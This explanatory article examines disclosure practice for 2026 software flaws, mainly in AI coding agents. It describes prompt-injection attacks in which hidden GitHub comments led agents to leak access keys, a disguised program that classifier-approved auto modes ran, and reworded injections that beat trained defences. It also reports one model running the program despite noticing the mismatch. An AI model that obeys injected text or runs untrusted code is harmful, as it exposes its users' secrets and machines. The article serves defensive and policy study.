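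The second outcome occurred in October 2026 with HTTP2Shell, a flaw in Brotli, a Google compression library that many other programs include. TechRadar's *Microsoft and others scramble to patch 'HTTP2Shell' flaw* reports that Google and Node.js, a widely used system for running web servers, released fixes on 21 October. A public proof of concept appeared on GitHub the next day, and fixed Python packages followed on 23 October, so Python users spent a day with a public example and no fixed package to install. Microsoft fixed .NET in an emergency update over a weekend. The damage may have been small, since the published example reportedly ran an attacker's code only on a deliberately weakened build, and TechRadar knew of no malicious use.

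### When an embargo breaks

Organisations that share an embargoed report often label it under the Traffic Light Protocol, which dates from 1999. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains in its 30 October edition that red restricts a message to named recipients, amber to an organisation and its clients who need to know, and green to a trusted community. Messages marked clear can be shared with anyone. The labels have no legal force and work only because participants respect them.

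That same month, details of PHP2Shell, a serious flaw in the web programming language PHP, leaked onto the discussion site Hacker News a day before the embargo ended, and PHP's developers had to rush out their release. Akamai, a company that protects websites, blames the people who then competed to publish first in its essay *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*. One independent researcher published a proof of concept before the patch was out, and attackers began trying to exploit the flaw before most administrators knew of it. Akamai wants companies to send protections and private warnings to their customers first, and to hold their blog posts until the official advisory is out.

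Protective measures can also reveal a vulnerability. Fastly complains that another provider reacted to the leak by switching on a blocking rule across its whole network before the agreed date. Anyone could send requests to that network, see which ones it refused and work out what the rule was designed to detect. Fastly competes in this market, so it is not a neutral judge. Its rival could answer that the details were already circulating and that its customers were safer with the rule than without it. Customers have a strong claim to that protection after a leak, but a rule switched on before any leak mainly exposes people who use other providers.

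Calif, the firm that found PHP2Shell, lost control of another secret within weeks. The 20 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Calif announced Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, ahead of schedule because word had leaked. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon. They could do so because the work was nearly finished, which is one advantage of even a broken embargo over none.

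### Comment and Control

Among AI tools, the multi-vendor case with the fullest public record is Comment and Control, an attack on AI agents that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automating work on a project. The security engineer Aonan Guan discovered the attack and first made it work on an Anthropic product, then tested other products with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* dates the reports from October 2025. Guan published on 15 April 2026, so the private period lasted about twice the usual 90 days.

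The agents read pull requests and issues that strangers can write, and they run on machines that hold the project's access keys. An attacker writes text instructing the agent to collect the keys and include them in its normal output, such as a review comment or a proposed change, and then reads them on GitHub. In two of the three products, submitting the text was enough to start the agent. With GitHub's Copilot agent, a member of the project had to assign it the issue, but the attacker's instructions were in a hidden HTML comment, as in the developer's example.

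ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the surviving version of Guan's own account, describes how the three vendors responded. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds Guan's later explanation of Google's and Anthropic's changes.

| | Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | Google, Gemini CLI Action | GitHub, Copilot agent |
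|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the report | Rated it critical, CVSS 9.4 | Accepted it | Closed it as a known issue, then reopened it |
| Change | Blocked one command | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions | No specific fix; "exploring ways" to restrict access |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| What it told users | New security notes in the documentation | No advisory | No advisory |

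All three changes left the basic arrangement in place. Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used to list running programs and their secrets, but he notes that another ordinary command retrieves the same information. He did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. Google warns the model to be careful but leaves it the same tools. Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets its task requires, so that a review agent that doesn't need to run commands cannot run any.

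GitHub had more defenses in place than the others before Guan's report. Its agent ran behind a filter for secret values, a scanner for leaked keys and a firewall, and Guan got past all three. When GitHub told him that it already knew about the problem and could not reproduce it, he used the product's own code to show that GitHub had built the filter to stop this kind of leak. GitHub then reopened the report but still described the cause as an architectural limitation. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that GitHub's security plans of March 2026 include a firewall for outgoing traffic and tighter limits on which jobs can see which secrets.

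Anthropic's response is harder to interpret. It scored the flaw near the top of the scale, yet told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The $100 matches what its later written policy offers for reports that lead only to a documentation change, although Anthropic had also changed the code in this case. A vendor may reasonably say that a tool is meant only for trusted contributions, but users can act on that only if they are told, and a note in the documentation mostly reaches people setting the tool up for the first time.

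### A fix without an advisory

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the vendors, including Microsoft-owned GitHub, assigned a CVE or published an advisory. The omission matters most to projects that pin their automation to one version of a tool. Many do this so that a compromised update cannot reach them, and they change versions only when they have a reason. Vulnerability scanners give them one by comparing installed versions with the public list of CVEs. If a flaw has no CVE, the scanner reports nothing and the old version keeps running.

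Attackers are better placed than most users to learn of the vulnerability. Anthropic's change is visible in the tool's public code, where anyone can see which command it now blocks and infer why. But when a fix to open code is unannounced, only people who study such changes are likely to notice it.

Updating also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. A project whose agent leaked a key in January still has to cancel that key, and its maintainers will only know to do so if someone tells them the agent could leak keys. Guan advises teams that use Copilot to check the issues they have assigned to it for hidden comments. The vendor of a hosted product such as Copilot can change the software for everyone at once, so advice on checking for past attacks may be the most useful thing an advisory could contain.

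Advisories also help people who can't update and people who don't need to. Hackaday's account of Java4Shell lists the affected Java versions and processors, so owners of ARM servers can see that they aren't affected. It also gives a start-up option that disables the faulty code for anyone who has to wait to update. A similar notice for Comment and Control could have included advice for projects to withhold secrets from any agent that reads strangers' text.

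The vendors have an argument for avoiding a CVE here. An entry normally names the version that fixes the flaw, and a version that blocks one command fixes very little, so calling the flaw fixed could make users overconfident. But an advisory could describe the change as partial, and Google showed in a related case that a vendor can describe this sort of problem in general terms.

That case came from Elad Meged of Novee Security, who tested the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own code. In *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he told Help Net Security that Anthropic paid for his findings over several rounds, and that each patch showed him where the new boundary was and where to look next. He objects to treating each bypass as a separate, closed matter when they all come from the same design, though he does not call the fixes careless.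 Google published an advisory with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and titled it an update to the trust model. Meged praises that title because it names the structural problem.

### Ten minutes after a public fix

In August 2026 the maintainers of cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, handled a vulnerability report quickly and in the customary way. The flaw let a visitor read files outside the folder a server was supposed to share. The first three dates below come from CIRCL's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026).

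- On 11 August, the OCaml security team received the report.
- On 14 August, the maintainers posted a fix on GitHub for others to review.
- On 20 August, they released the corrected version, 6.3.0.
- On 29 August, the CVE record appeared with a severity of 8.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026).

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, said his website was receiving probes for this type of flaw about ten minutes after the fix went up for discussion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *28th August 2026*). Review normally takes a few days, and he considers a release within a week or two reasonable. The maintainers were prompt by that standard, but attackers still had six days between the public fix and the release.

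Madhavapeddy concludes that automated watchers are reading public code. The timing supports this but doesn't prove it, because ordinary scanners constantly send similar requests to websites. The probes also don't show whether a language model wrote them, though he did check that one could have. According to 0dev's *AI Coding Agents Can Now Weaponize Bug Rumors Within Minutes*, a short digest of his post, Claude Fable refused to produce an exploit, but DeepSeek V4 Pro produced one.

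According to the same digest, GitHub, which assigns CVE identifiers for many open-source projects, now takes three to four weeks to assign one, up from a few days. Waiting for the identifier before announcing a fix may therefore take longer than writing the fix did. If a project goes ahead without one, as cohttp did, it has to rely on users reading its own announcement. Cohttp's maintainers posted *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* on the OCaml discussion forum, where it would reach active OCaml developers more easily than someone running an old server. People who install the library through the Debian operating system may wait even longer for the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* notes the fix in 6.3.0 but lists the library as vulnerable in every Debian release it covers.

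One remedy is to review security fixes in private and publish the change only with the finished release. That would have closed the six-day gap, but fewer people would have been able to catch a mistake in the fix, and small projects have few reviewers.

### Rediscovery and leaks through AI services

An embargo is worth keeping only while outsiders don't know about the vulnerability, and maintainers now doubt that they stay unaware for long. The lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, says on his blog (daniel.haxx.se) that security reports are arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He now gets more than one a day, and they are better than ever. If many people use similar models to search the same code, some of them will find the same bug, and not all of them will report it.

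In April 2026 Stanley asked Openwall's oss-security list whether embargoes still made sense. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat a discovery made with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in private. He also worried about colleagues pasting embargoed reports into public AI services for help with a fix or an advisory. The provider might train its next model on the text, and a stranger might then use that model to find the flaw.

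Greg Dahlman's reply in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) took the two worries separately. He thought the likelihood of rediscovery depended on how the bug was found. Almost anyone could find a bug that a small model finds on a desktop computer, but not one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. This seems a better test than whether the finder used AI at all, although reports seldom state the cost and prices keep falling.

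Dahlman pointed out that a 14-day embargo ends long before a new model could be trained on the text, and he thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main concern. Other colleagues told Stanley that new data took about six months to reach the models and that some business contracts forbid training on customers' text. Stanley was not sure that every company would keep such promises or that the delay would last.

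A coding agent can also expose an embargoed report even if nobody pastes it in. Dahlman quotes a statement from Cursor's forum that its agent could, by design, read files without asking, except those the user had listed as off limits. A maintainer who saves a confidential report next to the code and then asks the agent for help with something else may unknowingly send the report to an outside company.

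### What maintainers propose

The next day, Stanley made a fuller case for openness in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). He explains that his projects receive so many reports that handling them privately itself causes accidents, and that details leak before the companies that distribute the software have had enough warning. Publishing each report on receipt, he argues, would let the whole community help with the fix and end the conflict with maintainers who have come to depend on AI assistance and resist working without it.

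Dahlman expected the opposite effect on workload, because every public report becomes an emergency that interrupts other work without producing a fix any sooner. He also argued that language models speed up finding flaws more than fixing them securely, since in his view they write code that is both correct and secure only about half the time. If so, publishing immediately would mostly help attackers.

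Lucas Holt, another participant, made the more modest demand that anyone who uses AI to find a bug and intends to publish it should also use AI to draft a patch. That would help if the patches were good, but if Dahlman is right about the quality of generated code, maintainers would have to check the patch as carefully as the report.

Stanley decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and to be careful with shared AI services when working on an embargoed flaw, rather than make immediate publication a rule. His approach fits projects with open code and many contributors. The maker of a closed AI tool would gain much less from it, because outsiders who read the report could attack the product but could not write the fix.

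### Reporting to European authorities

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has limited how long some manufacturers may keep actively exploited vulnerabilities to themselves. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must provide fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe incidents affecting a product's security have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notification.

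A private report from a researcher does not start this clock. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission, and the recitals exempt vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. CurXecute, MCPoison and Comment and Control would not have qualified on the evidence their finders published. One of the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub might have qualified if it had succeeded and the vendor had learned of it.

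The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" could plausibly cover a model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text, which NVIDIA wants to keep out of the CVE system. A vendor that declines to assign a CVE to a prompt injection may therefore have to report it once attackers use it.

Whether the duty applies to an AI tool depends on how the vendor supplies it. The Act covers software that a company places on the EU market and that connects to a device or network, including products already on sale. On a plain reading, this includes editors such as Cursor, command-line agents such as Claude Code and browsers such as Atlas. The Act also covers remote processing that the product needs to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for, so a hosted model can count as part of a downloaded agent when the same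 company makes both. It is less clear whether the model counts when it belongs to another firm. An assistant that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act, as is open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main requirements begin to apply, manufacturers must publish information about vulnerabilities once a fix is available, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Until then, the Act does not stop a vendor from fixing a privately reported flaw without publishing an advisory.

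## Reports that vendors reject, ignore or leave unfixed

The coding agent's vendor may close the developer's report about the GitHub issue as "informative", a label for reports that call for no action, or may never reply. In either case, the agent still obeys hidden comments, its users don't know that it does, and the developer has no agreed publication date to wait for. Several finders were in this position in 2026 after reporting vulnerabilities in widely used coding tools.

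### What a finder can do next

Finders usually start by escalating to someone at the vendor with more authority than whoever closed the report. New evidence helps. For example, GitHub reopened Guan's report on its Copilot agent after he used the product's own code to answer the company's objection.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can also take over communication with the vendor. It can't force the vendor to fix anything, but because it sets a 45-day deadline, the publication date no longer looks like a personal threat from the finder.

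If the vendor still does nothing, the finder can publish a warning that names the product and a precaution but withholds the attack. This works when the precaution reveals little. For example, the finder could tell users to keep the agent away from issues opened by strangers, which gives attackers almost nothing new. But if users can only protect themselves by blocking a particular file, the warning has to name that file, and an attacker can work out the attack from there.

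Some finders now publish everything without trying the other options first. The Record reports that Ammar Askar released a working exploit for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, after giving a GitHub security contact about an hour's notice. He said that Microsoft had silently fixed an earlier bug he found, without crediting him, and had denied that it affected security. He said he would publish future VS Code bugs the same way. His complaint may be fair, but an hour gave Microsoft almost no chance to protect the editor's users, who had no part in the dispute.

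### Mindgard and Cursor

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave Cursor far longer. The flaw it found has nothing to do with a model. When the Windows version of the Cursor editor opened a project, it looked for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, in several places, including the project's own folder. If that folder contained a program called git.exe, the editor ran it without asking. Opening a stranger's project could therefore run a stranger's program with all the user's permissions. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives this timeline:

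- On 15 December 2025, Mindgard found the flaw and emailed the address in Cursor's security.txt file. It wrote again three days later.
- On 13 January 2026, having heard nothing, it asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor. Two days later Cursor's head of security explained that an automated invitation to the company's private HackerOne programme had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report there.
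- On 16 January, the report came back as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the case the same day.
- Between 16 February and 1 April, Mindgard asked four times for an update and got no answer from Cursor.
- On 1 June, it told HackerOne that it intended to publish.
- On 14 July, it published full details.

By then, the flaw had been private for 211 days. Mindgard says in one place that Cursor released more than 70 versions during the dispute, and in another that it released more than 197. Cursor was handling other reports in the meantime. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 13 February Cursor published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which Novee had reported and Cursor had fixed. Mindgard's first unanswered request came three days later.

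Cursor replied the day after publication in a forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. It said it operates under "a shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into their environment, and that flaws that depend on malicious material already in that environment generally fall outside its bug bounty. Cursor called the practical risk limited because the flaw affected only Windows and required a file with a specific name. For customers who work with untrusted projects, it recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. It also admitted that it had not given Mindgard a timely answer.

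In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard objects that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard adds that Cursor had not shown the setting would stop this attack, since the editor searched for Git while still opening the project. Mindgard had not tested this either. The doubt was reasonable, because the security company Cymulate had found that GitHub's Copilot CLI ran a planted git.exe before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

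Mindgard had last confirmed the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16, and told The Hacker News that it had not checked any newer version. By July the current version was 3.11. According to Cyber Security News, Cursor later told reporters that it had addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. If so, the flaw was already patched when Mindgard announced it as unpatched, but Mindgard could not have known, because Cursor had told neither Mindgard nor its own customers. Cursor's forum post of 15 July did not mention a fix.

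One customer described the effect in a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*. The customer's security team had paused use of Cursor and could find only press coverage about whether the flaw remained. The customer's own test suggested that a recent version no longer ran the planted file. Cursor staff then confirmed in the thread that the code had changed and accepted the criticism of the company's communication.

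Cursor updated its original post in August to say that the editor now finds Git at a validated location and refuses to run a copy from the open folder, and that users should install version 3.13.25 or later. The update covers only the editor and does not mention Cursor's command-line tool, in which Cymulate had reported the same weakness. The flaw's CVE identifier came from VulnCheck, a security company that can assign them, rather than from Cursor. VulnCheck published the record, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), three days after Mindgard's post, with a CVSS score of 8.8. The record lists 3.2.16 as affected but does not name a fixed version, so customers still need Cursor's forum post to know which version to install.

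Other vendors had responded similarly to reports of the same weakness. According to The Hacker News, none of the vendors had fixed it when Cymulate published its findings in June. GitHub paid a bounty for the report on Copilot CLI and later downgraded it to low severity. Google accepted the report on Gemini CLI but released no patch. OpenAI rejected the report on its Codex desktop app, reasoning that anyone who can replace git.exe already has access to the system. OpenAI misunderstood the attack, which only requires someone to publish a project and wait for a developer to open it.

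### GhostApproval

Cursor's users had not clicked to approve the planted program. In GhostApproval, the security company Wiz's name for another flaw, some users clicked "approve" on a prompt that named the wrong file.

The flaw relies on symbolic links, a decades-old Unix feature. A symbolic link looks like an ordinary file but points to another one. A hostile project can include a link that looks like its own settings file but points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, such as the list of keys accepted for login. If the project's instructions lead the agent to edit the "settings", the agent changes the sensitive file instead, which may give the attacker lasting access to the machine.

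Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes tests of six coding tools in early 2026, all of which followed the link.

| Tool | Reported | What the user saw | Position on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | 12 February | No prompt | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Claude Code | 14 February | A prompt with the link's name | Report rejected, later versions warn |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed on 22 May |
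| Cursor | 27 February | A preview with the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Windsurf | 2 March | A choice to accept or reject, after the edit | Acknowledged on 23 June, no fix announced |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | An offer to undo, after the edit | Fixed on 27 May |

Amazon and Google each took about 12 weeks. Wiz dates Cursor's fix to 5 June, when Cursor published a CVE record, but Mindgard was already testing version 3.2.16 on 30 April. If version 3.0 contained the fix, Cursor's users probably had it at least five weeks before anyone told them about the vulnerability.

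Anthropic rejected the report within a day as "outside our current threat model". It reasoned that the user had confirmed trusting the folder before starting the session and had then explicitly approved the edit. But versions of Claude Code from 2.1.173 onwards check where a link leads and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added this warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report.

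This explanation is hard to reconcile with Wiz's results, which list a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.42. The first warning may have missed the case that Wiz tested, or one of the version numbers may be wrong. Neither company has publicly explained the difference. If Anthropic's dates are right, its February reply was strange, because the company could have told Wiz that the product already had a warning and asked why the test hadn't triggered it.

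ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has exploited GhostApproval. Neither Augment nor Windsurf had told Wiz of a fix by the time it published.

### Plugin4Shell

The next flaw affected people who had been more careful than most. Coding agents can install plugins, which add features, from online marketplaces. A marketplace that has reviewed a plugin can pin it to the reviewed version by recording that version's commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that Git calculates from the code. The agent is then supposed to install exactly that code.

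The security company AIR found in May 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. In the first three, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit the way Git handles names to make the agent fetch different code, while the pin still looked intact. Gemini CLI had a separate fault with the same result. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the swapped code can reach a plugin installed months earlier without the victim clicking anything.

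The attacker first has to control a plugin that people use, which AIR argues is realistic. In earlier research, a plugin AIR had built spread to more than 26,000 agents. AIR also found 925 agent skills (packaged instructions that extend an agent) that had been hijacked from their maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. AIR benefits from alarm about plugins because it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers from Plugin4Shell, but two vendors considered the flaw serious enough to patch.

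AIR told all four vendors in June and published on 17 September. By then, Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google had retired Gemini CLI, so existing copies will stay vulnerable. It was advising users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use this kind of pinning.

Four days later, Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, still listed Copilot as unfixed. On 6 October, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) named the same fixed versions of Claude Code and Codex. The published accounts include no explanation from Microsoft. Microsoft could be disputing the severity or working on a difficult fix, and Copilot users cannot tell which.

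### The AI Now demonstration

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that the weakness it demonstrated on 8 July 2026 cannot be fixed by adding a missing check, as AIR's four vendors could do. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a widely used programming library, including a hostile program disguised as part of a security check. The library's documentation recommended running the security check, in wording that would look routine to a human reader. When the researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security, both agents ran the hostile program without asking the user.

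The attack works only if the user has switched on auto-mode in Claude Code or auto-review in Codex. In these settings, a classifier approves commands it rates as safe and refers the rest to the user. Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code beside it but ran it anyway. The researchers report repeated successes but give no success rate.

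AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* says that the researchers contacted both companies and offered to help them verify the findings, but it doesn't say when. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* repeats the statement without a date, and neither company had replied to ITPro by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. The brief cites web pages consulted on 2 July, so the researchers were still working on it six days before publication. They may have told the vendors about an earlier version, but nothing public shows that either company had weeks to respond.

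Milanov and Khlaaf say that their attack falls outside both companies' security disclosure policies. This is debatable for OpenAI, whose Safety Bug Bounty has a 50 per cent success-rate threshold that the attack might have met. Measuring the attack's success rate would have shown whether it did.

They say they published quickly because they consider the weakness inherent in language models and so did not expect a patch, and because they wanted organisations to take precautions as soon as possible. Their public code replaces the hostile program with a harmless one, and they offer the original only to AI companies and researchers who ask for it.

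Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI agreed that training could not remove the weakness, but he told Infosecurity Magazine that the setup was also to blame. The agent read untrusted material, ran commands and had access to a sensitive machine, all in one process with only a classifier as a safeguard. If he is right, the vendors could have changed the setup, for example by requiring a person's approval before the agent runs any program that came with the code under review.

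### What a click on "approve" covers

Anthropic and Cursor both argued that responsibility lay with the user, which is a reasonable position. A coding agent is useful because it changes and runs code, and the user often knows whether an odd-looking project comes from a colleague or a criminal, while the vendor cannot. Someone who trusts a hostile project's folder is also at risk without a symbolic link, for instance from a build script they run on purpose. If vendors had to treat every such case as a vulnerability, they might have to show a warning before nearly every action. AI Now, which is critical of the vendors here, cites research suggesting that people stop paying attention to constant prompts.

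Wiz responds that consent requires accurate information. In its test of Claude Code, the approval prompt named a settings file in the project, but the edit would change a file somewhere else. A user who read every prompt carefully would still have approved the edit. To find out which file would change, the user would have had to inspect the project's files for links before each approval, whereas the software can check where a link leads before it displays the prompt. Claude Code had this information in the test, because the model's visible reasoning had identified the real target.

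Anthropic's argument also doesn't easily explain the second prompt. If trusting a folder made the user responsible for everything that followed, Claude Code would have no reason to ask again before an edit. It asks because people may trust a project but still want to check particular changes, and they can't check a change if the prompt names the wrong file. Anthropic's engineers appear to have agreed, since the company says they had added the warning before Wiz wrote. *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, by the commentator clinesec, calls Anthropic's position coherent but criticises the company for first disputing the report and assigning responsibility to the user.

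Approving a prompt should therefore make the user responsible only for the action it describes and the consequences they could expect from that action. By this test, the user in GhostApproval did not approve the edit that the tool made. Anthropic would have the better argument if the prompt had shown the edit's true location and the user had still approved it.

Cursor's case is weaker because, under the default settings, the user didn't have to click anything to approve. The user only opened a folder, and developers open unfamiliar folders to find out what is in them. Mindgard accepts that Cursor may decide which reports earn a bounty but insists that customers' security is a separate question. Cursor eventually changed the code without changing its view of the bounty, which suggests that the two can be separated. In Plugin4Shell, the user agreed to install one version of a plugin and received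 another, and no published account describes a vendor blaming the user.

The AI Now demonstration is harder to judge. People who switch on auto-mode agree to let a classifier approve commands, and they can expect it to make mistakes. The user in the demonstration also asked for "security testing", which might reasonably include running a project's own checks. But both companies advertise these modes as safer than unrestricted access, and people usually ask for a security review because they don't yet trust the code. The vendors chose to let the classifier approve programs supplied by the project under review.

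### When publishing an unfixed flaw protects users

Even when a vendor is wrong to reject a report, publishing the flaw may leave its users worse off. Publication is most likely to protect users when they have a workaround, other people could easily find the flaw, and the vendor has had time to produce a fix. Without a workaround, the news only frightens users. Keeping a flaw secret does little to protect them if it is easy to find, and a fix is usually better than any workaround.

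| | Mindgard and Cursor | GhostApproval | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workaround for users without a fix | Block the file, or open projects on an isolated machine | Avoid untrusted projects or isolate them | Leave Gemini CLI; restrict Copilot's plugins |
| Ease of discovery by others | High | High | Moderate |
| Time before publication | 211 days | 146 days for Augment, 128 for Windsurf | 79 to 108 days |

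Mindgard had the best case for publishing. Companies could block programs named git.exe in project folders on Windows machines they manage, and individuals could open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine. Cymulate had already described the same weakness in several tools, and researchers had demonstrated a very similar attack on another Git program in 2020. A warning without details would have achieved little, since the blocking rule contains the file's name. Mindgard should still have tested the current version first, because its readers needed to know whether updating would help.

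Wiz also had good reason to publish, but its choice of details is easier to question. The technique is old, and once Amazon and Cursor had released fixes with CVE records, attackers could guess that similar tools had the same fault. Augment and Windsurf had each had more than four months to fix it. Wiz included a working example while users of those two tools had no fix, and its advice was mostly for vendors and for customers of its own detection product. It could have left out the example and told those users to keep their agents away from strangers' projects. Leaving out the example would have helped only slightly, because anyone familiar with symbolic links could reconstruct the attack from a description.

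The case for publishing Plugin4Shell differs by product. Users of Claude Code and Codex could update. Google was never going to fix Gemini CLI, so waiting would only have prolonged its users' exposure. The case is least clear for Copilot, which Microsoft had not yet fixed. But Microsoft had had roughly the usual 90 days, and only an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could use the flaw. Publication also let Copilot's users partly protect themselves by using only plugins hosted on GitHub until Microsoft acted. GitHub refuses the kind of name that the attack depends on, while Bitbucket and privately run servers accept it.

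AI Now clearly met the first two conditions. Users can switch off the automatic modes or keep agents that run commands away from untrusted code, and other researchers had published similar attacks in May and June. The third condition can't be checked without knowing when AI Now told Anthropic and OpenAI. Milanov and Khlaaf would say that the date hardly matters, because no amount of time would produce a complete fix. But a few weeks might have produced a partial fix, such as a rule against running programs from the code under review. AI Now withheld the hostile program, which reduced the harm of not waiting for a partial fix.

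## Turning a reported attack into tests and training tasks

A vendor can use a reported attack to test its model and train the next version, whether or not it pays a bounty or publishes an advisory. But a report usually contains only one working attack text. In the GitHub example, the developer can supply one hidden comment that made an agent close an issue. A model trained on that comment may learn to ignore its exact wording but still obey a stranger who makes a different request in different words.

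*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measured how much an attack's wording can matter. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading text from an attacker. The benchmark's standard attack, which presents the attacker's instruction as an important note, worked in 10.4 per cent of about 950 test cases against Qwen3.6-35B, whose weights anyone can download. When a second copy of Qwen rewrote the note up to 600 times per case, the success rate rose to 68.2 per cent, and 99 per cent of the successful versions still used at least one technique from the original. A model that usually resists a known attack text can therefore still be vulnerable to rewordings that use some of the same techniques.

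Training a model on too few attack methods can make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added machine-written attacks, most of them built on two templates, to a model's adversarial training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

### From one report to many tasks

The vendor therefore has to turn the report into a family of tasks that share a method but differ in wording, goal and setting. For the GitHub example, the family could look like this:

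| Field | Reported case | Variants to add |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise an issue | Sort new issues, review a pull request |
| Method | A direct command to any AI agent, hidden from human readers | The same method in new words, hidden in other ways |
| What the attacker controls | The title and body of one issue | A comment, a pull request, an email |
| Simulated setting | A copy of a small project, with a stand-in for GitHub | Other projects, an inbox |
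| Attacker's goal | Close the old request about colours | Change a label, edit a file, send out a dummy access token |
| Success check | A program reads whether the old request is closed | A program reads the label, the file or the outgoing data |
| Check on normal work | The summary describes the display bug | The agent completes the new request |
| Harmless counterpart | The developer asks the agent to close the old request, and it does | The developer asks for each of the other actions |
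| Reserved for testing | Unsuitable, since the finder may publish the text | Every variant set in an inbox, and every variant that sends out a token |

To identify the method, the vendor must find out which part of the attack made it succeed. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish how an attacker delivers an injection, how they construct its text and what they want it to achieve. The vendor can test these by changing one at a time. If the agent also obeys the command when it is in plain view, the HTML comment only hid the attack from people, and a model trained to distrust HTML comments would still be vulnerable.

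The task should let the attacker know and do only what a real stranger could. A stranger can file an issue and find the old request's number in the project's public list, but cannot edit the developer's request or the agent's settings. Researchers often allow attackers more than this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which contestants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The paper treats the resulting success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because real attackers rarely know so much.

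The setting has to be simulated so that the agent doesn't close a real issue, but its realism can affect the results. Dziemian and colleagues built their coding scenarios from copies of open-source projects and transcripts of real coding tools. Attacks succeeded less often in these than in the other scenarios, perhaps because the models had seen similar material in their safety training.

A program can check the GitHub task by reading the state of the old request when the agent finishes. Goals that involve wording also need a judge model. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked the agent's action, and a judge model scored the agent's final answer on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 10, and every score had to exceed 7.

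The vendor also needs to check that the model delivers the summary. Otherwise, a model that refuses to read issues would get a perfect score. The harmless counterpart exposes a model that has only learned never to close anything. Each task needs several runs, since many of the competition's successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

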